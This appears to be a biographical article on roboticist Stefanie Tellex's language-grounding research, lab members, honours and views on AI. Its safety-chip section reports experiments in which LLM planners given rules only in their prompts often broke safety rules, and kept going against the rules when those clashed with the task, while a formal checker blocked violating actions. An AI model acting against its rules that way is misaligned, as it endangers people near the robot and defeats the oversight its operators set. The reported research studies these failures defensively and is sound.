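They used Cleanup World, a simulation in which a robot pushes objects between colored rooms. Its lowest level has single steps north, south, east and west, the middle one has rooms and doors, and the highest has only rooms.

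For example, the language model assigns the command "Take the block to the blue room" to the highest level and produces the template `blockInRoom block0 roomIsBlue`. The template describes the room by its color, so it still works if someone swaps the rooms. A lookup table then finds the blue room, say `room1`, which gives the goal `blockInRoom block0 room1`. The planner first chooses the sequence of rooms, then the doors between them, and finally the individual steps. The model assigns "Go north a little bit" to the lowest level, so the planner can choose the steps without planning a sequence of rooms first.

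The lookup table is enough only because every room has its own color. If two rooms were blue, the robot would need something more like G3, Tellex's earlier model for working out which object a phrase refers to.

Arumugam and colleagues showed online workers videos of ten tasks and asked for commands at a fine, medium or coarse level of detail. They collected 3,047 usable commands, then repeatedly trained the system on nine-tenths of them and tested it on the rest.

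| Language model | Correct level | Correct goal |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Model 2, a statistical translation model | 79.9% | 27.3% |
| Neural network that ignores word order | 93.5% | 36.1% |
| Recurrent network, separate parameters for each level | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| Recurrent network, shared parameters | 95.9% | 80.5% |

Recurrent networks process a sentence word by word, and their use of word order accounted for most of the difference. The comparison with IBM Model 2 is somewhat unfair to the 2015 work, which used a similar translation model, because the test left out that work's model of likely tasks and behavior. The evidence for multiple levels is stronger, since a recurrent network trained only on coarse commands got 88% of those right but only 14% of fine-grained ones.

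Planning in levels also often saved time. In the original simulated world, the hierarchical planner was at least twice as fast as an ordinary one in over half the cases, but slower in 23%. When the group made the world larger, the hierarchical planner let the robot start moving within a second on 90% of the tasks, while the ordinary planner took more than 20 seconds on half of them. These timings cover only commands that the language model had interpreted correctly.

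Some errors came from differences in point of view. The robot in the videos faced south, and some workers called that direction north because it was straight ahead of the robot. The model classified 31% of "north" commands as "south". A bigger limitation is that each command had to stay at one level, whereas people often mix levels in a sentence. The group also demonstrated the system on a real Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, with an expert speaker, but gave no accuracy figures for it.

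### Conditions over time

"Go to the blue room but avoid the red room" is hard to express with an ordinary reward function, because the function depends only on the current situation. Once the robot is in the blue room, its position doesn't show whether it came through the red one.

Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, translated such commands into linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for conditions over time. With $B$ and $R$ for being in the blue and red rooms, the command becomes

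$$\Diamond B \wedge \Box \neg R$$

or "eventually blue, and always not red". (The paper's own list of examples has $\neg\Box R$ for the second half. Strictly, that says only that the robot must not be in the red room all the time, but the accompanying English makes the intention clear.)

A neural translation model produced exactly the right formula for about 93% of commands about rooms, and for 86% to 87% of commands about moving blocks from a table to a bin. Adding training examples made by swapping color words raised these figures to about 95% and 94%. The original commands corresponded to only 15 formulas for the rooms and two for the blocks, so the scores are less impressive than they look. Gopalan and colleagues also tested formulas missing from the training data, and concluded that handling them was still an open problem.

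The model occasionally reversed a command, which would send a real robot to the room it was supposed to avoid. The version of LTL they used, which Michael Littman and colleagues had developed to work with standard planners, also caused a problem because its conditions hold only for a limited, random length of time. A simulated robot that was supposed to leave red blocks alone started picking them up after scanning had revealed about five to ten blocks. In the 2020s, Tellex returned to enforcing constraints, this time for robots run by language models.

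*Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (Oh, Patel and colleagues, 2019) combined the two ideas. The system handled conditions over time at several levels of detail, planned faster than a single-level method on over 95% of tasks, and ran on a drone.

### Students and colleagues

In October 2016, the lab had three doctoral students and nine undergraduates, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Prof works to develop interactive robotic assistant*. David Whitney worked on language, Oberlin on manipulation and Nakul Gopalan on perception, although most of Gopalan's papers with Tellex are about planning and language. Eric Rosen, an undergraduate who had joined in 2014, was starting a project on virtual reality.

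Whitney and Rosen led the lab's 2017 study of object fetching, which continued Tellex's work on robots that ask questions. In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, they and their colleagues had the robot point at its best guess and ask "this one?" only when it was unsure. In a study with 16 participants, this was 25% faster and 2.1% more accurate than an existing method.

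Gopalan completed his doctorate in October 2019 with the dissertation *Learning to Ground Natural Language Instructions to Plans* (Gopalan, 2019). Tellex directed the dissertation, and its readers included Littman and George Konidaris, both of Brown. Gopalan then became a postdoctoral researcher at Georgia Tech. According to her website (Nguyen, *Thao Nguyen*), Thao Nguyen, a co-author of the 2019 drone paper, also earned her doctorate under Tellex and is now an assistant professor at Haverford College.

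James MacGlashan, first author of the 2015 reward-function paper, was a postdoctoral researcher at Brown. He and Littman developed BURLAP, a planning and learning toolkit that the lab connected to the game Minecraft. By the time of the fetching study, he had moved to the company Cogitai. Dilip Arumugam worked on all three main papers on goals from 2015 to 2018 and co-led the 2017 paper with Siddharth Karamcheti. Lawson Wong, who held a Croucher Foundation fellowship, co-wrote the 2017 and 2018 papers.

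Konidaris came to Brown in 2016 and collaborated with Tellex on virtual reality and other subjects. Brown CS (2022) announced his promotion to associate professor with tenure from July 2022 and noted that he had co-founded the motion-planning company Realtime Robotics. He also co-wrote *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018). The group found research robots exposed on the public internet, where strangers could have accessed their sensors or moved them, and recommended ways for labs to protect their robots.

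### Honors and tenure

Tellex's main individual honors from these years were:

| Year | Honor | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | AI's 10 to Watch | *IEEE Intelligent Systems* |
| 2015 | Young Faculty Award | DARPA, the US defense research agency |
| 2016 | Sloan Research Fellowship | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation |
| 2016 | Early Career Faculty Award | NASA |
| 2017 | CAREER Award | National Science Foundation |
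| 2017 | Joukowsky Family Assistant Professorship | Brown University |
| 2018 | Early Career Research Achievement Award | Brown University |

Her Brown University speaker biography gives the years for the first five, but attributes the 2013 honor to *IEEE Spectrum* rather than *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, the magazine named in Brown CS's *Stefanie Tellex Has Been Promoted To Full Professor* (2025). That announcement omits her Sloan fellowship, but Brown University's *Tellex awarded Sloan Fellowship* (2016) names her as one of 126 new fellows.

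The NASA award supported research on robots that infer what an astronaut wants and ask when they are unsure, for example whether she meant the Phillips or the flat-head screwdriver. One aim was to let one astronaut supervise more robots (Polhemus, 2016, *Stefanie Tellex Wins A NASA Early Career Faculty Award For Human-Robot Collaboration*). Tellex's Joukowsky chair was one of sixteen faculty appointments made in the same round (Brown CS, *Stefanie Tellex Has Been Named The Joukowsky Family Assistant Professor*). The 2018 award recognized her research as a junior faculty member (Polhemus, 2018, *Stefanie Tellex Wins An Early Career Research Achievement Award*).

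MIT Technology Review also put the lab's work on robots that share what they learn on its list of Ten Breakthrough Technologies for 2016. Tellex probably never received the magazine's Innovators Under 35 award (TR35), which goes to individuals and is easy to confuse with the list. Her speaker biography includes the list but no TR35, and Brown's 2019 and 2025 promotion announcements don't mention one either. The 2025 announcement is weak evidence by itself, since it also omits her Sloan fellowship and CAREER Award. Stefanie Mueller of MIT received a TR35 in 2022, and the shared first name may have added to the confusion.

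Brown promoted Tellex to associate professor with tenure, effective July 1, 2019. She credited her students and collaborators and said she had "truly found an academic home" in the department, according to Brown CS's *Stefanie Tellex Has Been Promoted To Associate Professor With Tenure*.

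## The AI Institute, a full professorship and public writing, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Tellex published a review article, *Robots That Use Language*, with Cynthia Matuszek, Hadas Kress-Gazit and her former student Nakul Gopalan. According to the Humans to Robots Lab, the review took a roboticist's point of view, in which a robot has to map words to parts of the physical world, which it knows only through its sensors. The review was soon out of date, because within about three years large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4 could handle almost any phrasing. Tellex's group had achieved this for only a few kinds of command, after collecting thousands of examples.

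Tellex reviewed the field again in *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu et al., 2024), which concentrated on work since the arrival of LLMs and left earlier work to the 2020 article. She was one of five equal contributors, as was David Watkins of the AI Institute, who later co-wrote a newsletter with her.

### Symbols and vectors

The survey arranges methods on a spectrum. At one end, a system translates a sentence into a human-designed formal language, such as linear temporal logic (LTL), computer code or a list of named skills. For example, "Avoid the red room" becomes a short formula, and other software finds a route that satisfies it. At the other end, a neural network turns the sentence and camera images into vectors (long lists of numbers) and outputs movements without using named rooms or rules.

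A formal language gives each command a precise meaning and leaves less to learn, so the system needs less data. People can also inspect the result and sometimes prove that the robot will obey it. However, the robot cannot follow a command that the language cannot express. The vector methods have no such limit and may generalize much further, but they need far more data and computing power, and Cohen and colleagues saw no clear way to get safety guarantees from them. They cited an industrial standard, ISO 61508, which they described as requiring proof of fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, or less than one in eleven years of continuous operation.

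Most real systems mix the two. Google's SayCan uses an LLM to choose from a fixed list of skills, each a neural network. The survey criticizes such papers for saying little about the list, although success depends on having the right skills at the right level of detail. It also acknowledges that large amounts of data might eventually work better than hand-built structure, if researchers can find enough robot data.

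The main change for Tellex's own research was that translating English into logic became much easier. In 2018, her lab had to collect commands and train a translation model on them. An LLM can now often do this with a few examples in its prompt. The survey concludes that the harder questions are now which formal language to use, where it comes from and how its symbols connect to the physical world.

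### The safety chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches. It used an LLM to plan the robot's actions and a formal check to test them before the robot carried them out. Tellex was the senior author of the paper, which appeared at ICRA 2024, a major robotics conference.

A person first writes each safety rule in English. An LLM replaces the things named in the rule with placeholders, translates the sentence into LTL, and fills in the names of objects the robot knows about. "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes

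$$\neg\,\text{grabbed}(\text{pie})\;\;\mathcal{U}\;\;\text{in}(\text{salmon},\text{freezer})$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". Read strictly, the formula also requires the salmon to go into the freezer eventually, which the English does not. (For similar rules in the robot experiment, the group used a weaker "until" without that requirement.) The fridge has also become a freezer. Someone who knows LTL therefore checks each formula before the robot uses it, which is easier than writing one from scratch.

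The software joins the approved formulas with "and" and converts them into an automaton, a chart that records which conditions the robot has met so far and which moves are still allowed. Before each action, the software checks where the action would lead and blocks it if the rules could no longer be satisfied from there. It also stops the robot from declaring itself finished while a rule such as "go to the television after shelving the book" is unmet.

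After the software blocks an action, the LLM will probably propose something similar, so the software also explains why it blocked the action. In one example, the task is to go to the toilet, but the robot must enter the bedroom before the living room and the living room before the bathroom. The LLM proposes the bathroom, gets an error message about the living room, proposes the living room, and gets another about the bedroom. It then produces a plan to visit all three rooms in the right order.

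Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, with one to five rules per task. One set of rules concerned only the order of rooms, while the other also involved objects, as in "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it."

| Agent | Rooms: task completed | Rooms: rules obeyed | Objects: task completed | Objects: rules obeyed |
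|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| LLM with the rules in its prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| The same, with expert-worded rules | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

They then ran two tasks with up to ten rules on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The safety chip again obeyed the rules every time and completed 98% of the tasks. The LLM with the rules in its prompt also completed 98%, but it obeyed the rules in only 34% of runs, and in none of the runs with more than five rules. When the rules contradicted the task, the safety chip abandoned the task, while the other agents continued and broke the rules.

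The 100% figures follow almost directly from the design. The software blocks every action that would violate a correct formula, and the simulator gave it the exact location of everything. In the Spot experiment, the group assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures. The results with unchecked formulas are more informative, because they show that mistranslated rules allowed some violations and also interfered with the task. A robot in a real kitchen would have to judge from its cameras whether the fridge was open, which Cohen and colleagues called a key challenge for any such system. The prompt-only results describe a 2023 model and are now mostly of historical interest.

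### One more sentence

Tellex returned to the problem with newer models and a group led from Drexel University. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added hand-written constraints to two standard planning puzzles, with 100 for each. In BlocksWorld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. In CoinCollector, an agent searches a house for a coin.

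Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them, and the task is to swap red and blue. The solution takes four actions: lift the red block, put it down, pick up the blue block, and stack it on the red one. The rule "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after" adds two more actions in the middle. If the rule is that no stack may ever have more than one block, the puzzle is impossible, so the model should find no plan.

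The group tested LLMs as "planners", which wrote the list of actions themselves, and as "formalizers", which translated the puzzle into a formal language so that a conventional solver could look for a plan. According to the abstract, one-sentence constraints "consistently" halved performance, but the results section reports only that performance always fell and often halved. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model, lost about 30%. On puzzles with 50 blocks, the constraints cut the better DeepSeek models' performance by more than half. When the group replaced all the names with nonsense words, the formalizers still did well on the original puzzles, but adding constraints then cut their performance by at least two thirds.

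The planners did better than the formalizers overall, both with and without constraints. This complicates the case for the safety chip a little. Putting a rule into logic lets a person and a program check it but doesn't make the translation correct, so the safety chip depends heavily on the expert's check. The LLMs did worse with a planning language that had its own syntax for constraints than with the ordinary version, because they made more syntax errors in it. Huang and colleagues suspected that the LLMs had seen too little of it in training.

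Each model had only one chance to produce a plan, and the group called the puzzles "oversimplified". The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the drop may well be smaller for stronger models released since. The paper appeared in the 2026 proceedings of ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics.

### At the AI Institute

For part of this period, Tellex was a visiting fellow at the AI Institute, now the Robotics and AI (RAI) Institute. The exact dates of her fellowship are unclear, because neither the Institute's profile of her nor its interview gives any. Hyundai founded the Institute in 2022, and she was there by May 2024, when the survey listed her at both Brown and the Institute. The safety chip paper of September 2023 lists only Brown as her affiliation, but this is weak evidence about when she started, since researchers often list only the institution where they did the work.

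She told the AI Institute in an interview that she was working there full-time. The interview calls her an associate professor, so it took place before July 2025. The full-time arrangement had presumably ended by spring 2026, when she was teaching at Brown. She seems to have kept some connection to the institute, because a May 2026 paper lists her at both places and neither appears to have announced that she has left.

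Her group at the Institute worked on foundation models (large neural networks trained on broad data) for navigation and for learning skills. She said that LLMs and vision models were already powerful, but robots could do very few things. She wanted to increase the number of skills from five or ten to a thousand, which would take a lot of data.

*Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, May 2026) takes up the survey's suggestion that robots should learn skills and symbols together. It addresses a problem with robots that learn by copying demonstrations, which can learn to press a button or push a block but often need new demonstrations or retraining to combine these skills in a new order. A conventional planner can work out the order if it is told which facts are true at each moment, such as whether a barrier is open. Usually,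 one model controls the robot and a separate one tracks the facts, so their outputs can conflict. The robot might be reaching for a red cube while the other model predicts that a blue one will end up in the box.

Their method uses one model for both:

$$(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{z}) \sim p(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{z}\mid\mathbf{o})$$

Here $\mathbf{o}$ is what the robot currently observes, $\mathbf{x}$ is a short sequence of movements, and $\mathbf{z}$ gives the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that each fact will be true at each step. The model starts from random noise and refines the movements and the facts together. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, looks again and repeats. A fact counts as true if the model's confidence in it is above 0.5. When a skill has had its intended effect, the planner chooses the next one.

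The group's main test was a simulated puzzle in which the robot must press a button to open a barrier before it pushes two blocks into place. In a physical test, a robot packed four colored cubes into a container. Quartey and colleagues reported that the joint model was competitive with separate models and often better, and that the planner could combine skills in orders that were not in the training data. One possible weakness is that the same model moves the robot and predicts whether the movement has worked, although it makes a new prediction after each observation. Eric Rosen, once an undergraduate in Tellex's lab, was a co-author from the Institute. The paper was accepted for IROS 2026, another major robotics conference, according to the website of her Brown colleague and co-author George Konidaris (Konidaris, in *George Konidaris*).

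### Full professor

Brown promoted Tellex to full professor, effective July 1, 2025. Brown CS announced the promotion before the university's governing body had approved it, but her Brown CS faculty page, *Stefanie A Tellex*, now gives her title as Professor of Computer Science. The announcement also mentions two recent awards she shared with her co-authors, Best Poster at an ICRA 2025 workshop on language in task and motion planning and the IROS RoboCup Best Paper Award, but it doesn't give the paper or year for the second. It lists older honors too, including a DARPA Director's Fellowship and Brown's Richard B. Salomon Faculty Research Award.

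Tellex is teaching Introduction to Robotics in fall 2026 and has no course scheduled for spring 2027. Her doctoral students include Ivy He, who works on robotics and human-computer interaction (Brown CS's *Ivy He*).

Many more people would like to join the lab. Tellex and Watkins (2026), in *Go Find Your Robot*, published on November 23, reported that 163 people from 22 countries had written to Tellex that year, including 74 prospective doctoral students and 32 high school students. All but one of the high school students named a specific paper of hers. She could not answer everyone separately, so she used AI to find common themes and replied to them all in one post. She wrote that a robotics Ph.D. matters mainly because people who have one tend to have spent a long time "sitting next to the robot, making it do interesting things", and that many people can do that without a university.

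### Views on robots and AI

Tellex's best-known comments on the social effects of robots, including her thoughts on inequality and automation, appeared in a 2017 *New Yorker* article by Sheelah Kolhatkar. The article also featured two members of the lab, Rebecca Pankow and John Oberlin, who had programmed its Baxter robot to pick the petals off a daisy. In a post titled "Robotic Overlords?" on the Humans to Robots Lab site, Tellex praised Kolhatkar's work on what she called a "very important issue".

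In her interview with the AI Institute, she argued that software was holding robots back more than hardware, because a person operating a robot by remote control can get it to do tasks that it can't do on its own. This is a good argument for the tasks a remote operator can manage, since the machine is the same in both cases. She did not think the mechanical problems were solved, and hoped to improve the software until hardware became the bottleneck again. In five to ten years, she wanted to see a robot that could arrive in a new place and learn, within a couple of days, to do anything it was physically capable of.

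Her most general claims about AI come from her work with Watkins. They wrote a chapter, "Elephants Don't Write Sonnets", for Konidaris's book *Designing an Intelligence*, and started a newsletter, *What to Tell the Robot*, to reach a wider audience. The newsletter was running by August 2025. That month, Watkins described the chapter on his social media feed (*David Watkins*) as an update of "Elephants Don't Play Chess" for the age of LLMs. In that 1990 paper, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI should begin with machines that sense and act in the physical world. In April 2026, the lab described the book as forthcoming in a post about the chapter (Humans To Robots Laboratory, 2026).

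Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a computer should count as intelligent if it could pass for a human in a text conversation, and one of his sample requests was for a sonnet. *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets*, from the Humans To Robots Laboratory, accepts that LLMs have passed this test "by many measures" but calls them "incredibly sophisticated 'calculators' for words" and denies that they are truly intelligent. A similar complaint led Tellex to leave question answering as a student.

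The case is strongest against the test, because a conversation by text shows only how someone handles words. It can't show whether they could find the cup they are talking about or notice that it is about to fall. An elephant would fail, yet it finds its way around, remembers places and deals with other elephants. So a text test can miss intelligence, and a system can pass without an ability that every healthy animal has. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) supports this side, arguing that a system without a body lacks the physical constraints that shaped human intelligence, though it acknowledges that this claim is more contested than the claim that symbols need grounding.

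But a flawed test doesn't show that those who pass it are unintelligent. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, separates people who think LLMs have passed and are therefore intelligent, those who think LLMs have passed but aren't intelligent, and those who think LLMs haven't passed. Tellex and Watkins are in the second group, so they need another reason to deny that LLMs are intelligent. If that reason is the lack of a body, the main reply is in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), which argues that words must connect to something, but not necessarily through a body. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) treats chatbots' weak perceptual and social awareness as current limitations that researchers are working to overcome, and states that it is increasingly hard to regard humans as uniquely intelligent.

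The "calculator" comparison has since become harder to defend. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Finding such a proof takes intelligence in any ordinary sense of the word. But mathematics requires no camera or gripper, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. Household work has neither advantage. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026), published in December 2026, described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks robots had yet taken on. The claim that LLMs are not intelligent now looks too strong, but Tellex's point that fluent language doesn't give a robot physical competence has held up.

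Tellex uses the technology despite her doubts. *The First Hit is Free* (Tellex and Watkins, 2026), published on May 7, recounts how a colleague, James Tompkin, showed Tellex his setup for writing a research proposal with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. She was "immediately addicted" and soon used Claude every day. It wrote out mathematics that she had spent more than ten years trying to persuade a student to do, and then implemented the algorithm. Students in her Brown course that semester could use AI however they liked, even to deliver their presentations, and several did.

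She thought this worked only for people who already knew what they were doing. When she used Claude to update the software for an old AIBO robot dog, it kept changing the source files, although she could tell the fault was in a configuration file. She had to redirect it several times, but Claude still made the job much faster. She also gave it her lab's recent papers and asked for new research ideas, which she called "terrible." She didn't describe the ideas, and this was one researcher's experience with the models of spring 2026. She didn't know how students would acquire the deep knowledge they need if AI did the work, and cited a comparison from *The New Yorker* between using a forklift to move a pallet and using one to lift weights. For the newsletter, she and Watkins decided to use AI freely and take full responsibility for whatever they publish.

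Tellex does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI regulation. Humans To Robots Laboratory's *Substack*, the post that announced the newsletter, names safety as one of its subjects, but her research papers deal with more immediate safety problems, such as keeping a robot out of a nursery or making sure it holds a full cup of coffee upright.
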